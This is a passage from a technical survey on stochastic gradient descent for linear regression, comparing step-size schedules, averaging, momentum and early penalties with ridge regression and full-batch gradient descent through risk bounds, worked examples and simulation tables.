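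For Gaussian noise independent of the inputs, the variance also has a lower bound of the same form. The two constants differ by a factor of at least 6,400, so the theorem determines how the variance scales but constrains its size only loosely. The bias bounds match less closely, and the upper one has an extra factor of log(s + K) in the scatter term. The upper bound also requires γ < 1/(3α tr(H) log₂(s + K)), which is about 0.005 in the worked example, compared with 0.20 for plain averaging.

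The loss in the rates is modest. With s = N/2 and the largest step size of this order, the excess risk for eigenvalues k^(−(1+r)) is at most of order

N^(−r/(1+r)) · (log N)^((r−1)/(1+r)).

For eigenvalues k⁻², the logarithmic factor disappears because the smaller step size also reduces the variance. For eigenvalues 2^(−k), the bound is log²(N)/N, which is a factor of log(N) larger than the bound for averaging.

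### Polynomial decay on the same problems

The classical alternative divides the step size by a power of the elapsed time, γ_t = γ/(t − s)^c for t > s, with c between 0 and 1. Ge and colleagues had shown in 2019 that geometric decay, such as halving, has the better worst case. This left open whether polynomial decay might win on particular problems. *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize* largely rules that out. With s = N/2 and the same initial step size, it proves for every problem that satisfies its assumptions that

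excess risk with halving ≤ C · (1 + (U/σ²) log N) · excess risk with polynomial decay,

where C is a constant and U is the unlearned signal from the bias bound, averaged over the run. Halving is therefore never worse by more than a constant factor, provided that (U/σ²) log N is bounded. It is enough that ‖w₀ − w*‖² is at most of order σ²γN/log N. With nearly noise-free labels the theorem gives no useful guarantee, although the logarithm may come from the proof, since the bias bound behind it is probably not tight.

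The recursions for Gaussian inputs give the actual errors in the worked example. The target again lies along v₁₀, and each decay starts halfway through.

| Output | Bias error | Variance error |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate, constant step size | below 0.0001 | 0.049σ² |
| Plain average | 0.005 | 0.0012σ² |
| Tail average, s = 5,000 | below 0.0001 | 0.0022σ² |
| Moving average, β = 0.999 | below 0.0001 | 0.0036σ² |
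| Last iterate, halving | below 0.0001 | 0.0037σ² |
| Last iterate, decay with c = 1/2 | below 0.0001 | about 0.005σ² |
| Last iterate, decay with c = 1 | below 0.0001 | about 0.020σ² |

For c = 1, the step size drops to a tenth after ten steps. The 5,000 steps of the second half add up to about nine full-sized steps, far too few to remove the noise from the first half. Decay with c = 1/2 avoids this and performs almost as well as the halving schedule here. It does worse than halving for larger N because its final step size is of order γ/√N, which leaves a variance of the same order in the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

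The comparison also includes a simulation with 256 features and noise variance 1, covering six problems that combine two covariances with three targets. A grid search selected the best initial step size for each method and sample size, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The last iterate predicted significantly better with step-size halving in the second half than with polynomial decay.

### The best schedule for a power-law spectrum

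Halving is a schedule that theorists took over from practice and then analysed. Two papers from 2026 instead derive the schedule that minimises the final risk. Both assume eigenvalues λ_i = i^(−a) and a target whose signal also follows a power law, with source exponent r. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, start from a formula in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025). Let T be the sum of all step sizes and T_t the sum of those after step t. Up to constant factors, the excess risk of the last iterate is

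T^(−2r) + Σ_t γ_t² (1 + T_t)^(−(2 − 1/a)).

The first term is the signal not yet learned. In the second term, step t adds noise proportional to γ_t², and later steps gradually shrink that noise.

For a fixed T, only the noise term depends on how the schedule distributes the steps. Write the step size as a function γ(τ) of the remaining sum τ. The task is then to minimise ∫ τ^(−(2−1/a)) γ(τ) dτ while the number of steps, ∫ dτ/γ(τ), stays equal to N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the minimum has γ(τ) proportional to τ^(1−1/(2a)). Each step reduces τ by γ(τ), and solving for τ over time gives

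γ_t ∝ (1 − t/N)^(2a−1).

For eigenvalues i⁻² this is a cubic decay to zero.

The best choice of T depends on the difficulty of the target. If 2r > 1 − 1/a, the best schedule decays from the first step, its initial step size shrinks as a power of N, and the risk is of order N^(−2ra/(2ra+1)). No estimator can improve this rate under the usual source and capacity conditions. If 2r < 1 − 1/a, the ideal initial step size would exceed the stability limit. SGD should then hold the largest stable step size for most of the run and apply the same power decay only near the end, which gives a risk of order N^(−2r). For a = 2 and r = 1/8, the final decay takes up a fraction of order N^(−1/6) of the run, or about a tenth for a million examples if the constant is 1. This schedule resembles the warmup–stable–decay schedules that engineers use for large language models. In linear regression, however, the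 case 2r < 1 − 1/a arises only when w* has infinite length, because finite length implies r ≥ ½.

How a step-size schedule ends matters more than its exact shape. Li and colleagues show that any schedule which finishes like (1 − t/N)^p reaches the best rate if p > a − 1 and the user tunes its overall scale. Cosine decay has p = 2, so it reaches the best rate for a < 3, while linear decay has p = 1 and reaches it for a < 2. A schedule that decays too slowly at the end behaves as if a were only p + 1, which worsens the rate on easier targets. A schedule whose shape depends on t rather than t/N, such as 1/√t, can't reach the best rate however the user scales it.

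The derivation minimises a formula that matches the risk only up to constants, so it does not identify the exact optimum for SGD. Li and colleagues therefore also prove a theorem about SGD itself, for inputs with well-behaved fourth moments. It shows that with power decay, the last iterate achieves the rate N^(−2ra/(2ra+1)) with no logarithmic factor when 2r ≥ 1 − 1/a. Averaged SGD was already known to achieve this rate, but earlier bounds for the last iterate had extra logarithmic factors.

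*Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) found the same two regimes and the same exponent 2a − 1 through optimal control. Bordelon and Mori also optimised the step sizes numerically on the exact risk recursion, with 500 features. For a = 2 and an easy target, the optimised schedule followed the predicted form, and the excess risk fell as N^(−0.71), compared with N^(−0.56) for the best constant step size. For a = 5 and a hard target, it fell as N^(−0.5), compared with N^(−1/3). In both cases, the best schedule of the form t^(−c) had the same exponent as the best constant step size.

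Other tests went beyond linear models. In simulated kernel regression with a = 5 and 500 runs, Li and colleagues confirmed that power decay with p = 4.2 reaches the best rate and that cosine decay falls short of it, as predicted. They also trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-100. With all 100 classes, accuracy was highest when the final decay took up 40 per cent of the steps after warmup. With only two classes, animals and non-animals, accuracy was highest when decay took up all of those steps. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the experiment tests when to decay but not the exponent 2a − 1. Bordelon and Mori found that the best initial step size stayed constant as training grew longer for ResNets on CIFAR-5M, as in the hard regime, but shifted for small language models, as in the easy regime.

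### Momentum

Averaging and decay mainly control variance, whereas momentum is meant to reduce bias faster by carrying part of each step into the next. *Risk Bounds of Accelerated SGD for Overparameterized Linear Regression* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2023) analyses Nesterov's method with tail averaging. The method maintains two weight vectors, one with the ordinary step size γ and one with a longer step size Γ, and computes each gradient at a weighted average of the two. The limit on Γ is 1/(2α Σ_{i>m} λ_i) for a chosen index m. Since this sum leaves out the m largest eigenvalues, Γ can be well above the largest step size usable in plain SGD.

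In directions with small eigenvalues, each step of the accelerated method multiplies the mean error by a factor between 1 − (γ + Γ)λ_i and 1 − (γ + Γ)λ_i/2, compared with 1 − γλ_i for SGD. In directions with large eigenvalues, momentum slows SGD down because the second weight vector keeps pulling the iterate back towards older values. Li and colleagues tested this with 2,000 features, eigenvalues i⁻², noise variance 0.01, γ = 0.1 and Γ ≈ 0.53. Along v₁, SGD removes 10 per cent of the error per step, while the accelerated method removes about 6 per cent. Along v₂₀, the accelerated method is three to six times as fast as SGD. So in the simulations it predicted worse than SGD when the starting error lay along v₁, about equally well for v₂ and better for v₂₀.

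Acceleration increases variance. The bound for the accelerated method has Γ in place of γ in the tail, and its cut-off falls to 1/((γ + Γ)M), so more directions absorb noise. With Γ = 0.53, the noise bound deep in the tail is about 28 times that for SGD, ignoring constants. Acceleration therefore helps only when the signal lies mostly along small eigenvalues and the labels have little noise. Li and colleagues construct problems on which the bias bound for the accelerated method is multiplied by 0.9873 per discarded step, compared with 0.996 for SGD. But both risk bounds also contain a variance term of order σ²M^(−1/2), which acceleration does not improve.

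Bordelon and Mori also vary the momentum during training. In their hard regime, where bias is the bottleneck, an optimised momentum schedule achieves a better risk exponent than any step-size schedule.

### A penalty on the early steps

Kahalé's method addresses the part of the bias that comes from random inputs. It divides the run into three equal parts of m = N/3 steps, applies a ridge penalty Λ = (ln m)/(γm) during the first part only, and averages the iterates from the last part. With the penalty, each step multiplies the error in every direction by at most 1 − γΛ, including directions with tiny eigenvalues. Error that random inputs scatter into those directions therefore fades within the first part, whereas in ordinary SGD it would persist for most of the run. SGD then continues without a penalty from near the ridge solution.

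For the target along v₁ in the worked example, Λ is 0.024 and the ridge solution misses the target by 2.3 per cent. The second part starts with this small error, so it creates about 1,800 times less scatter than a run that starts from zero. There is no such reduction for a target along v₁₀₀, because the penalty suppresses it almost completely and SGD has to learn it in the remaining steps.

The benefit is clearest without label noise. For plain SGD and a power-law spectrum i^(−a), scatter limits the exponent of the risk to 2 − 1/a, however easy the target. Kahalé proves a rate of order

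(log N)² · N^(−2r + (2r−2)/a) for 1 ≤ r ≤ 3/2,

which raises the limit to 3 − 1/a. For a = 2 the best exponent rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The result covers the tail average and an iterate chosen at random from the last third, but not the last iterate. With label noise, the bound contains a variance of the usual order, σ² times an effective dimension divided by N, and the rates match earlier ones up to logarithms.

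### The variants side by side

The table's bias column gives, up to constants and lower-order factors, the fraction of the starting risk along a head direction that would remain if every step used the true gradient. The last column compares each variant with plain averaging.

| Variant | Bias in the head | Effective dimension | Cost in logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1/(γNλ_i)² | D, cut-off 1/(γN) | none |
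| Tail average, s = N/2 | (1 − γλ_i)^N | at most about D | none |
| Moving average | the larger of β^(2N) and (1 − γλ_i)^(2N) | cut-offs (1 − β)/γ and 1/(γN) | one in the head variance if 1 − β is of order (log N)/N |
| Last iterate, constant step size | (1 − γλ_i)^(2N) | none; the variance stays of order γ tr(H)σ² | not applicable |
| Last iterate, halving | (1 − γλ_i)^(2(s+K)) | D_K, cut-offs 1/(γK) and 1/(γ(s + K)) | one in the head variance, one in the step-size limit |
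| Last iterate, power decay with p > a − 1 | exponential in γNλ_i | of order (γN)^(1/a) for λ_i = i^(−a) | none, for 2r ≥ 1 − 1/a |
| Momentum with tail average | slower than SGD for large λ_i, faster for small | cut-off 1/((γ + Γ)M) | none |
| Early penalty with tail average | (1 − γλ_i)^(2N/3) | of order D | up to two in the noise-free rate |

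## SGD compared with ridge regression

With μ = 1/(γN), ridge regression and SGD learn the directions with eigenvalues above about the same threshold and neglect the rest. Their risk bounds also match, but the match fails in two respects, either of which can determine which method predicts better.

### The same head and tail terms

Suppose first that ridge regression could minimise the true risk. It would leave the fraction μ/(λ_i + μ) of the target w* along v_i, so its bias error would be

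½ Σ_i λ_i (μ/(λ_i + μ))² (v_iᵀw*)².

The squared fraction, (μ/(λ_i + μ))², is at most 1 and at most (μ/λ_i)². Using the smaller bound for eigenvalues on each side of μ gives a head sum and a tail sum, as for averaged SGD, with μ in place of 1/(γN). The variance can be bounded the same way, because the share learned, λ_i/(λ_i + μ), is at most 1 and at most λ_i/μ.

With a finite sample, the tail of the inputs acts as an extra penalty, as it does for the minimum-norm interpolator. The effective regularisation of ridge regression is therefore

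μ̃ = μ + (1/N) Σ_{i>k} λ_i,

where k is the number of eigenvalues above μ̃, up to a constant. Wu and colleagues set the ridge bounds, which come largely from Tsigler and Bartlett, beside those for SGD. For inputs with independent, light-tailed components and w₀ = 0, the terms are as follows, up to constants. Each column uses its own cut-off k.

| | SGD with tail averaging | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
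| Effective regularisation | 1/(γN) | μ̃ |
| Head bias | (1/(γN))² Σ_{i≤k} (1 − γλ_i)^N (v_iᵀw*)²/λ_i | μ̃² Σ_{i≤k} (v_iᵀw*)²/λ_i |
| Tail bias | Σ_{i>k} λ_i (v_iᵀw*)² | Σ_{i>k} λ_i (v_iᵀw*)² |
| Variance | (σ²/N)(k + (γN)² Σ_{i>k} λ_i²) | (σ²/N)(k + μ̃⁻² Σ_{i>k} λ_i²) |
| Lowest effective regularisation | of order tr(H)/N | (1/N) Σ_{i>k} λ_i |

Unlearned signal also adds error to SGD, which can multiply its variance bound by up to 1 plus the signal-to-noise ratio.

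### How close the match is in continuous time

The sharpest constants are for gradient flow, which is full-batch gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After time t, the step size times the number of steps, gradient flow has learned the share 1 − exp(−ts) along a sample eigenvector with eigenvalue s. Ali and colleagues compare it with ridge regression at μ = 1/t. Their factor of 1.69 follows from two inequalities that hold for every x = ts ≥ 0:

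exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x) and 1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985 · x/(1 + x).

The first inequality implies that gradient flow has no more bias than ridge regression in any direction, and the second implies that its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. Summing over the directions proves the bound for both the distance from w* and the error on the training inputs, whatever the target.

The same argument applies to the excess risk on new inputs only if the prior is isotropic, so that the target is equally likely to point in any direction. Excess risk weights the error by H, whose eigenvectors differ from those of the sample covariance, so the directions can no longer be treated separately. Averaging over all target directions restores the comparison. Ali and colleagues did not know whether the factor of 1.69 holds for every fixed target. Wu and colleagues have since proved a bound for general priors,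 with a constant that may be larger.

An isotropic Gaussian prior also favours ridge regression, because when the noise is Gaussian too, ridge regression with the best μ is the Bayes-optimal estimator. Gradient flow therefore cannot have a lower average risk. Ali and colleagues prove that tuned gradient flow has at most 1.22 times the average risk of tuned ridge regression. In their simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 uncorrelated features, the ratio was 1.0036 when both were tuned. When they matched the two methods by setting μ = 1/t, the ratio never exceeded 1.22 along the whole path. When they matched them by the length of the fitted parameter vector instead, it stayed below 1.01.

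Mini-batches add noise to this picture. Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares*, replace SGD on a fixed dataset by a stochastic differential equation. Its average path is gradient flow, and its random part has the covariance of the mini-batch gradients. The bias is therefore the same as for gradient flow, and the squared distance from w* is at most

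ridge bias + 1.69 · ridge variance + a mini-batch term,

where the mini-batch term is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. One part of that term fades as the residuals shrink. Another part comes from fluctuation around the least-squares solution, and it vanishes when the model can fit every training example, because the gradients of all examples are then zero at the solution.

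With 100 examples, 500 correlated features and batches of 20, the risk of stochastic gradient flow was 1.0032 times that of ridge regression at the points where each method's bias and variance balanced. Over the whole path, the calculated risk of SGD was at most 1.72 times the ridge risk, below the bound of 2.56. Ali and colleagues show that a discretised version of their equation has the same mean and covariance as SGD at every step, but they leave open how close the continuous equation is to SGD. Their batches also reuse examples from the same dataset, so the result doesn't cover one-pass SGD.

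### Faster decay against a lower floor

SGD with tail averaging reduces the head bias exponentially, whereas ridge regression reduces it only in proportion to (μ̃/λ_i)². For the target of length 10 along v₁₀ in the worked example, SGD with tail averaging had an excess risk of 0.0022 at γ = 0.101 and σ² = 1.

The risk formula that Mallinar and colleagues used for the interpolator also applies to ridge regression with positive μ. At the same effective regularisation of 0.00099, it gives a bias error of 0.0040 and a variance error of 0.0012. Ridge regression can reduce the bias only by lowering μ̃, which fits more noise along all the directions near the cut-off. Its excess risk is lowest, at 0.0026, when μ̃ is about 0.00035. The advantage of SGD is small here, but it can be very large on other spectra.

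Ridge regression has its own advantage when the signal lies along small eigenvalues. Stability limits γ to the order of 1/tr(H), so one pass of SGD can't lower the cut-off 1/(γN) below the order of tr(H)/N. With γ at half the limit in Zou and colleagues' bounds, the cut-off for Gaussian inputs is 6 tr(H)/N. Ridge regression allows any μ, so its cut-off is limited only by (1/N) Σ_{i>k} λ_i, which is never above tr(H)/N and is far below it when the eigenvalues decay fast. In the worked example, the lowest cut-off is about 0.0005 for SGD and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for ridge regression.

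For the target of length 100 along v₁₀₀, SGD had an excess risk of 0.41 even at γ = 0.2. Ridge regression with μ close to 0.00001 reduced this to 0.017 with the same 10,000 examples. When the spectrum decays slowly, the floor is high, and a slightly negative μ can be better than zero if there is little label noise.

### One-hot inputs

The most systematic comparison is by Zou, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems*. They ask how many examples SGD needs to match ridge regression's risk to within a constant factor, rather than how the two risks compare at the same N, because a small change in sample size can change the risk abruptly. They consider only ridge solutions with an excess risk below σ².

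The simplest case has one-hot inputs, in which exactly one feature equals 1 and all the others are 0, as when each feature stands for one word of a vocabulary. Feature i equals 1 with probability λ_i, so tr(H) = 1. For every such problem and every μ, SGD with a suitable step size matches ridge regression with the same number of examples.

One-hot inputs violate the fourth-moment condition, so this result needed its own proof. The proof is simpler than the general one because each example changes only one weight, so it can't spread error into other directions. If μ is at least 1/N, setting γ = 1/(μN) makes the two effective regularisations equal, and the bounds agree term by term. If μ is smaller, γ = 1 suffices. Each SGD step then sets the active weight to the latest label for that feature, and tail averaging smooths the result.

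Choosing a tiny μ gives ridge regression no advantage over SGD here, because a feature with λ_i well below 1/N usually doesn't appear in the sample, and both methods then leave its weight at zero.

### Gaussian inputs

With Gaussian inputs, every example carries some information about every direction, and ridge regression can exploit it with a small μ. SGD may then need more data. Let n be the number of examples for ridge regression, and let

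R² = Σ_i λ_i (v_iᵀw*)²/σ² and κ_n = tr(H)/(nλ_n),

with λ_d in place of λ_n if there are fewer than n features. Here R² is the signal-to-noise ratio, not the bound on ‖x‖² from earlier sections. Zou and colleagues prove that, for any μ, SGD matches ridge regression if it has at least

(1 + R²) · κ_n · log(κ_n R√n) · n

examples, up to a constant factor.

The factor 1 + R² accounts for the scatter from unlearned signal. Multiplying N and dividing γ by the same number keeps γN fixed, so the bias bound and the effective dimension D stay the same while D/N falls. If the labels have no noise, R² is infinite and the guarantee is empty. This is reasonable, because with more examples than features, ridge regression with μ = 0 then recovers w* exactly, while SGD still has some error after any finite number of steps.

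The factor κ_n is the ratio of SGD's lowest cut-off, tr(H)/n, to the n-th eigenvalue. A ridge solution with an excess risk below σ² can have at most about n directions in its head, because more would make its variance too large. In the worst case, SGD has to learn all of them, which takes on the order of tr(H)/λ_n = κ_n n examples. The logarithmic factor accounts for the extra steps needed to reduce the head bias to that of ridge regression.

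For eigenvalues i^(−a) with a ≤ 1 and a number of features of order n, κ_n is at most of order log n. If R² is also bounded, SGD needs at most n log² n examples, up to a constant. For a = 1, R² = 1 and n = d = 10,000, κ_n is 9.8, and the formula still gives about 135 times as many examples as ridge regression uses. For eigenvalues i⁻², κ_n would be about 16,000, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

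These requirements are for the worst target for SGD. Zou and colleagues also prove that equal sample sizes suffice when R² is bounded and all but a small part of the signal lies in the directions that SGD can learn quickly, those with eigenvalues above the order of tr(H) log(n)/n. They prove the same for a target with a random direction when the eigenvalues follow i^(−a) with a ≤ 1. However, for a < 1 and d proportional to n, their proof shows that the excess risk of ridge regression is itself of order σ² on these problems, so SGD only has to match a poor predictor.

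### One eigenvalue too small for SGD

A problem with two features shows that the factor κ_n is unavoidable. Zou and colleagues use covariance eigenvalues 1 and 1/(nκ) and put the whole target along the second eigenvector. Their target has length nκ, which makes the signal much stronger than the noise, but the example also works when the two are equally strong.

Let n = 1,000, κ = 100 and σ² = 1, so that λ₂ = 10⁻⁵, and let the target have length 316, which makes the signal variance 1. Predicting 0 then has an excess risk of 0.5. With γ = 1/6, half the theoretical step-size limit, SGD learns only 0.17 per cent of the target in 1,000 steps, so its excess risk stays at about 0.5. Learning 63 per cent of the target would take about 600,000 examples.

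Ridge regression with μ = 0 is ordinary least squares, which has an excess risk of 0.001 in this example. Its predictions don't depend on the units of the features. Multiplying the second feature by 316 would make both eigenvalues equal to 1 without changing those predictions, and SGD would then learn the target easily. SGD therefore does poorly here because the features are badly scaled, not because the data lack information.

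### When ridge regression needs quadratically more data

Ridge regression can need almost quadratically more examples than SGD. Zou and colleagues construct a Gaussian problem on which SGD with N examples has an excess risk of order σ²/N. To do as well, ridge regression needs at least on the order of N²/log² N examples for any choice of μ.

The covariance has one eigenvalue of 1, followed by about N² eigenvalues of 1/(N log N). The target has length σ and lies along v₁, so R² = 1. It has no component in the directions with small eigenvalues, but the fit can still pick up noise there. The squares of the small eigenvalues add up to about 1/log² N.

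For SGD, take a step size of about log(N)/N, which is of the same order as 1/tr(H). The discarded steps multiply the bias along v₁ by roughly (1 − γ)^N ≈ 1/N. The cut-off 1/(γN) = 1/log N is still far above the small eigenvalues, so the tail contributes only a constant to D:

(γN)² · (1/log² N) ≈ 1.

The head contributes one more direction, and the variance is therefore of order σ²/N as well.

Ridge regression with n examples has a bias of order σ²μ̃² along v₁. As long as the small eigenvalues stay in the tail, their contribution to the variance is of order σ²/(n μ̃² log² N). Lowering μ̃ reduces the bias and raises the variance, and their product doesn't depend on μ̃ at all. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so

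μ̃² + 1/(n μ̃² log² N) ≥ 2/(√n log N).

The two terms balance at μ̃² = 1/(√n log N). Even at this best setting, ridge regression reaches a risk of σ²/N only if n is of order N²/log² N. If μ̃ is so small that the tail directions count as part of the head, more than N directions contribute their full variance. The total variance then exceeds σ²N/n, so n has to be of order N² to reach the same risk. For N = 10,000, N²/log² N is about 1.2 million examples, ignoring constants.

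SGD avoids the trade-off because its bias decays exponentially, so it can learn v₁ accurately even with a high cut-off. An effective regularisation of 1/log N is enough, whereas ridge regression has to go down to about 1/√N for the same bias.

On this spectrum κ_N is about N, although the theorem states that κ_N is bounded. The gap doesn't depend on a large κ_N. If the tail instead has N − 1 eigenvalues each equal to 1/(√N log N), its sum of squares is almost the same, so the same calculation applies, and κ_N is close to 1. A similar construction produces the quadratic gap for one-hot inputs.

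### Six simulated problems and the overall verdict

Zou and colleagues also compared the methods in a simulation with Gaussian inputs, 200 features and noise variance 1. They used two covariance spectra, with eigenvalues 1/i and 1/i², and paired each with three targets whose i-th weight is 1, 1/i or i⁻¹⁰. They tuned γ and μ for each method, averaged over 20 runs, and recorded how many examples each method needed to reach the same risk.

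SGD did worst on the target with equal weights. Even there, the number of examples it needed grew almost linearly with the number ridge regression needed, so SGD needed more by only a nearly constant factor. The theorem would allow a far larger gap than the one observed, since κ_n is 328 at n = 200 for the eigenvalues 1/i². When almost all the signal lay along v₁, as with the weights i⁻¹⁰, SGD needed significantly fewer examples than ridge regression. The experiment used only 200 features, though, so it provides little evidence about models with far more parameters than examples.

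Wu and colleagues conclude that SGD nearly dominates ridge regression on well-conditioned problems, those where κ_n grows no faster than a power of log n. On these problems, SGD needs at most logarithmic factors more data than ridge regression, provided R² is bounded, and sometimes needs almost quadratically less. Neither method dominates over all linear regression problems. For power-law spectra i^(−a), ridge regression is worse than SGD by a power of N on very easy targets, with source exponent r > 1, and SGD is worse by a power of N on very hard ones, with 2r < 1 − 1/a.

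## SGD compared with full-batch gradient descent

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) seems to combine the strengths of SGD and ridge regression. It can reduce the bias along large eigenvalues exponentially, as SGD with tail averaging does. It can also reuse the N examples for any number of steps, so, like ridge regression, it can learn directions that one pass of SGD doesn't reach. Wu and colleagues (posted in 2025, presented at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory) compared the three methods problem by problem and proved that GD is never worse than ridge regression by more than a constant factor. Neither GD nor SGD has such a guarantee against the other, because each beats the other by a power of N on some problems.

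### GD is never much worse than ridge regression

Suppose GD takes t steps from zero, with a step size γ of at most 1 over the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance XᵀX/N. Wu and colleagues bound its excess risk by the same head, tail and variance terms as for ridge regression, with 1/(γt) in place of μ. GD's effective regularisation is therefore

μ̃ = 1/(γt) + (1/N) Σ_{i>k} λ_i.

The comparison depends on an inequality that Zou, Wu and colleagues proved in their 2022 work on multi-pass SGD. Up to constant factors, it bounds GD's shrinkage from both sides by that of ridge regression with μ = 1/(γt). GD's equivalent ridge penalty is at most 1/(γt) along every sample eigenvector, so GD shrinks no direction more than this ridge regression does. GD also learns at most twice the share that ridge regression does, so its variance is at most four times as large.

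The bias on new inputs is harder to bound because the penalties act along the eigenvectors of XᵀX/N, while the excess risk weights errors by H. Wu and colleagues treat the head and the tail separately and show that both parts of GD's bias satisfy the ridge bound.

The theorem assumes that the inputs have independent, light-tailed components along the eigenvectors of H, and that the label noise has mean zero given x. It also averages over targets with uncorrelated components, though Wu and colleagues regard this as a technicality. Finally, the signal ⟨w*, x⟩ must have a variance of at most bσ² for some constant b. This condition handles cases where ridge regression overfits so badly that its excess risk is of order σ². GD can then take zero steps and have an excess risk of at most bσ²/2, so the constant in the theorem depends on b.

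The comparison leaves out negative penalties, which can be optimal for ridge regression on some problems. Wu and colleagues conjecture that GD would still match ridge regression with negative penalties if it used step sizes up to twice as large. The iterates oscillate at such step sizes, but the training error still falls.

### The bias that longer training can't remove

The second term of μ̃, the extra penalty from the tail of the inputs, doesn't depend on t. Wu and colleagues proved that for any stopping time, GD's bias is at least a constant factor times that of the minimum-norm interpolator.

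Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*, sharpened this into upper and lower bounds that match up to constants when the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded. Write w_i for v_iᵀw*, and let

P = (1/N) Σ_{i>k} λ_i and Q = (1/N) Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

As long as k is below a constant fraction of N, the excess risk of GD is of order

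Σ_{i≤k} (1 − γλ_i)^(2t) λ_i w_i² + (P² + Q) Σ_{i≤k} w_i²/λ_i + Σ_{i>k} λ_i w_i² + σ²D/N,

where D is ridge regression's effective dimension at the same μ̃. The first term is signal that GD has not had time to fit, and it falls exponentially with t. In the second term, P is the tail's average contribution to the penalty, and Q measures how much this contribution fluctuates. SGD's bound has no counterpart to P. If P is large compared with the eigenvalues that carry the signal, GD is at a disadvantage.

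### A problem on which GD loses

Wu and colleagues construct such a case. The covariance has one eigenvalue of N^(−0.9) and d − 1 eigenvalues of 1/d, where d is at least N². The target has length N^0.45 and lies along v₁, so the signal has variance 1. The tail eigenvalues sum to almost 1, so P is about 1/N.

The interpolator's error can be worked out directly. Let u be the list of the N training values of ⟨v₁, x⟩. Its squared length is about Nλ₁ = N^0.1. The tail parts of the inputs are nearly perpendicular and have length close to 1, so XXᵀ is close to uuᵀ + I. Without label noise, the responses are N^0.45 u, and the interpolator's weight along v₁ is

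uᵀ(uuᵀ + I)⁻¹ · N^0.45 u ≈ N^0.45 · N^0.1/(1 + N^0.1).

Ridge regression on the true risk would give the same weight with μ = 1/N. The fraction 1/(1 + N^0.1) of the target is missing, which leaves a bias error of

½ · 1/(1 + N^0.1)²,

or order N^(−0.2). Stopping GD earlier only makes the weight along v₁ smaller.

GD can fit each training response partly through that example's own tail, so the training error reaches zero and learning stops before the weight along v₁ reaches its target. The part fitted through the tails does not help predict the response to a new input, because the new input's tail is nearly perpendicular to all the training tails.

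One-pass SGD also puts weight on the tails, but it uses each one only once. The prediction error on each fresh example therefore reflects almost all the remaining error along v₁, and SGD keeps reducing that error until the data run out. Wu and colleagues use the last iterate of SGD, starting at γ = 1/(4 tr(H)) and halving the step size every N/log N steps. The tail of the spectrum is so flat that it adds at most a constant to the effective dimension, and the variance is of order log(N)/N. The bias falls exponentially in N^0.1/log N, so the excess risk is also of order log(N)/N.

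The result holds even without label noise (σ² = 0), because the features outnumber the examples, so least squares can't recover w* exactly. According to Wu and colleagues, no one had previously shown that SGD can beat least squares on noise-free data. They leave open which method is best in that setting.

### How large N has to be

An exponential in N^0.1/log N becomes small only when N is very large. Wu and colleagues give no figures for this, so those below were calculated for this report from the formulas for this problem.

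Since tr(H) is close to 1, the initial step size is about 1/4. With halving, the step sizes add up to about N/(2 ln N), and SGD leaves the fraction exp(−N^0.1/ln N) of its starting risk. This fraction is 76 per cent at N = 10,000 and 75 per cent at a million, and it doesn't drop below 1/N until N is about 10³⁹. The table gives the bias errors, which start from 0.5. Its last two columns are for the last iterate at a constant step size γ, where the fraction of the starting risk left is exp(−2γN^0.1).

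| N | GD run to convergence | SGD, halving from γ = 1/4 | SGD, constant γ = 1/4 | SGD, constant γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.041 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.0033 |
| 10⁶ | 0.020 | 0.37 | 0.068 | 0.0002 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.0041 | 0.32 | 0.0034 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10³⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | below 10⁻²⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |

With the step sizes in the theorem, SGD overtakes GD only at about 10³⁰ examples, far more than any real dataset contains. With a constant step size of γ = 1, SGD is already ahead at 10,000 examples. This step size is above the limit of 1/3 that the general theory gives for Gaussian inputs, but it is stable here because all the inputs have nearly the same length.

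The slow start also comes from the choice of λ₁ = N^(−0.9). On this kind of spectrum, GD leaves a fraction 1/(1 + Nλ₁)² of the starting risk, and SGD leaves a fraction exp(−2γNλ₁). At γ = 1/4, SGD leaves less once Nλ₁ exceeds about 9.4. For example, with N = 10,000, λ₁ = 20/N, a flat tail over 10⁸ directions, and signal and noise of variance 1, the excess risk is about 0.0012 for GD and 0.00015 for the last iterate of SGD at γ = 1/4.

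The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer SGD with the schedule it analyses. But it does matter in practice for data with a very long, flat tail, where the useful direction is only moderately stronger than the tail's combined effect. Training GD for longer doesn't help on such data, but a negative ridge penalty close to −1/N would cancel most of the unwanted shrinkage.

### Spectra on which GD keeps up with SGD

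The tail has to contain many small eigenvalues with a large sum for GD to lose in this way. Wu and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the spectrum. For some constant C and every τ ≥ 1/λ₁,

τ Σ_{λ_i < 1/τ} λ_i ≤ C · (number of eigenvalues of at least 1/τ).

Here τ is the step size times the number of steps, so 1/τ is the cut-off. The left-hand side is the sum of the tail eigenvalues divided by the cut-off, and the condition requires it to be at most C times the number of head directions. To meet the condition, the spectrum has to decay fast, with no long gap between the large eigenvalues and the small ones.

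The next table divides the left-hand side by the number of head directions. A spectrum passes if this ratio stays bounded as τ grows.

| Eigenvalues | Ratio at τ = 10,000 | Ratio at τ = 1,000,000 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−i) | 0.08 | 0.10 | holds |
| i⁻² | 1.0 | 1.0 | holds |
| 1/(i log²(i+1)) | 5.7 | 9.3 | fails |
| N^(−0.9) and a flat tail, with N = τ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | fails |

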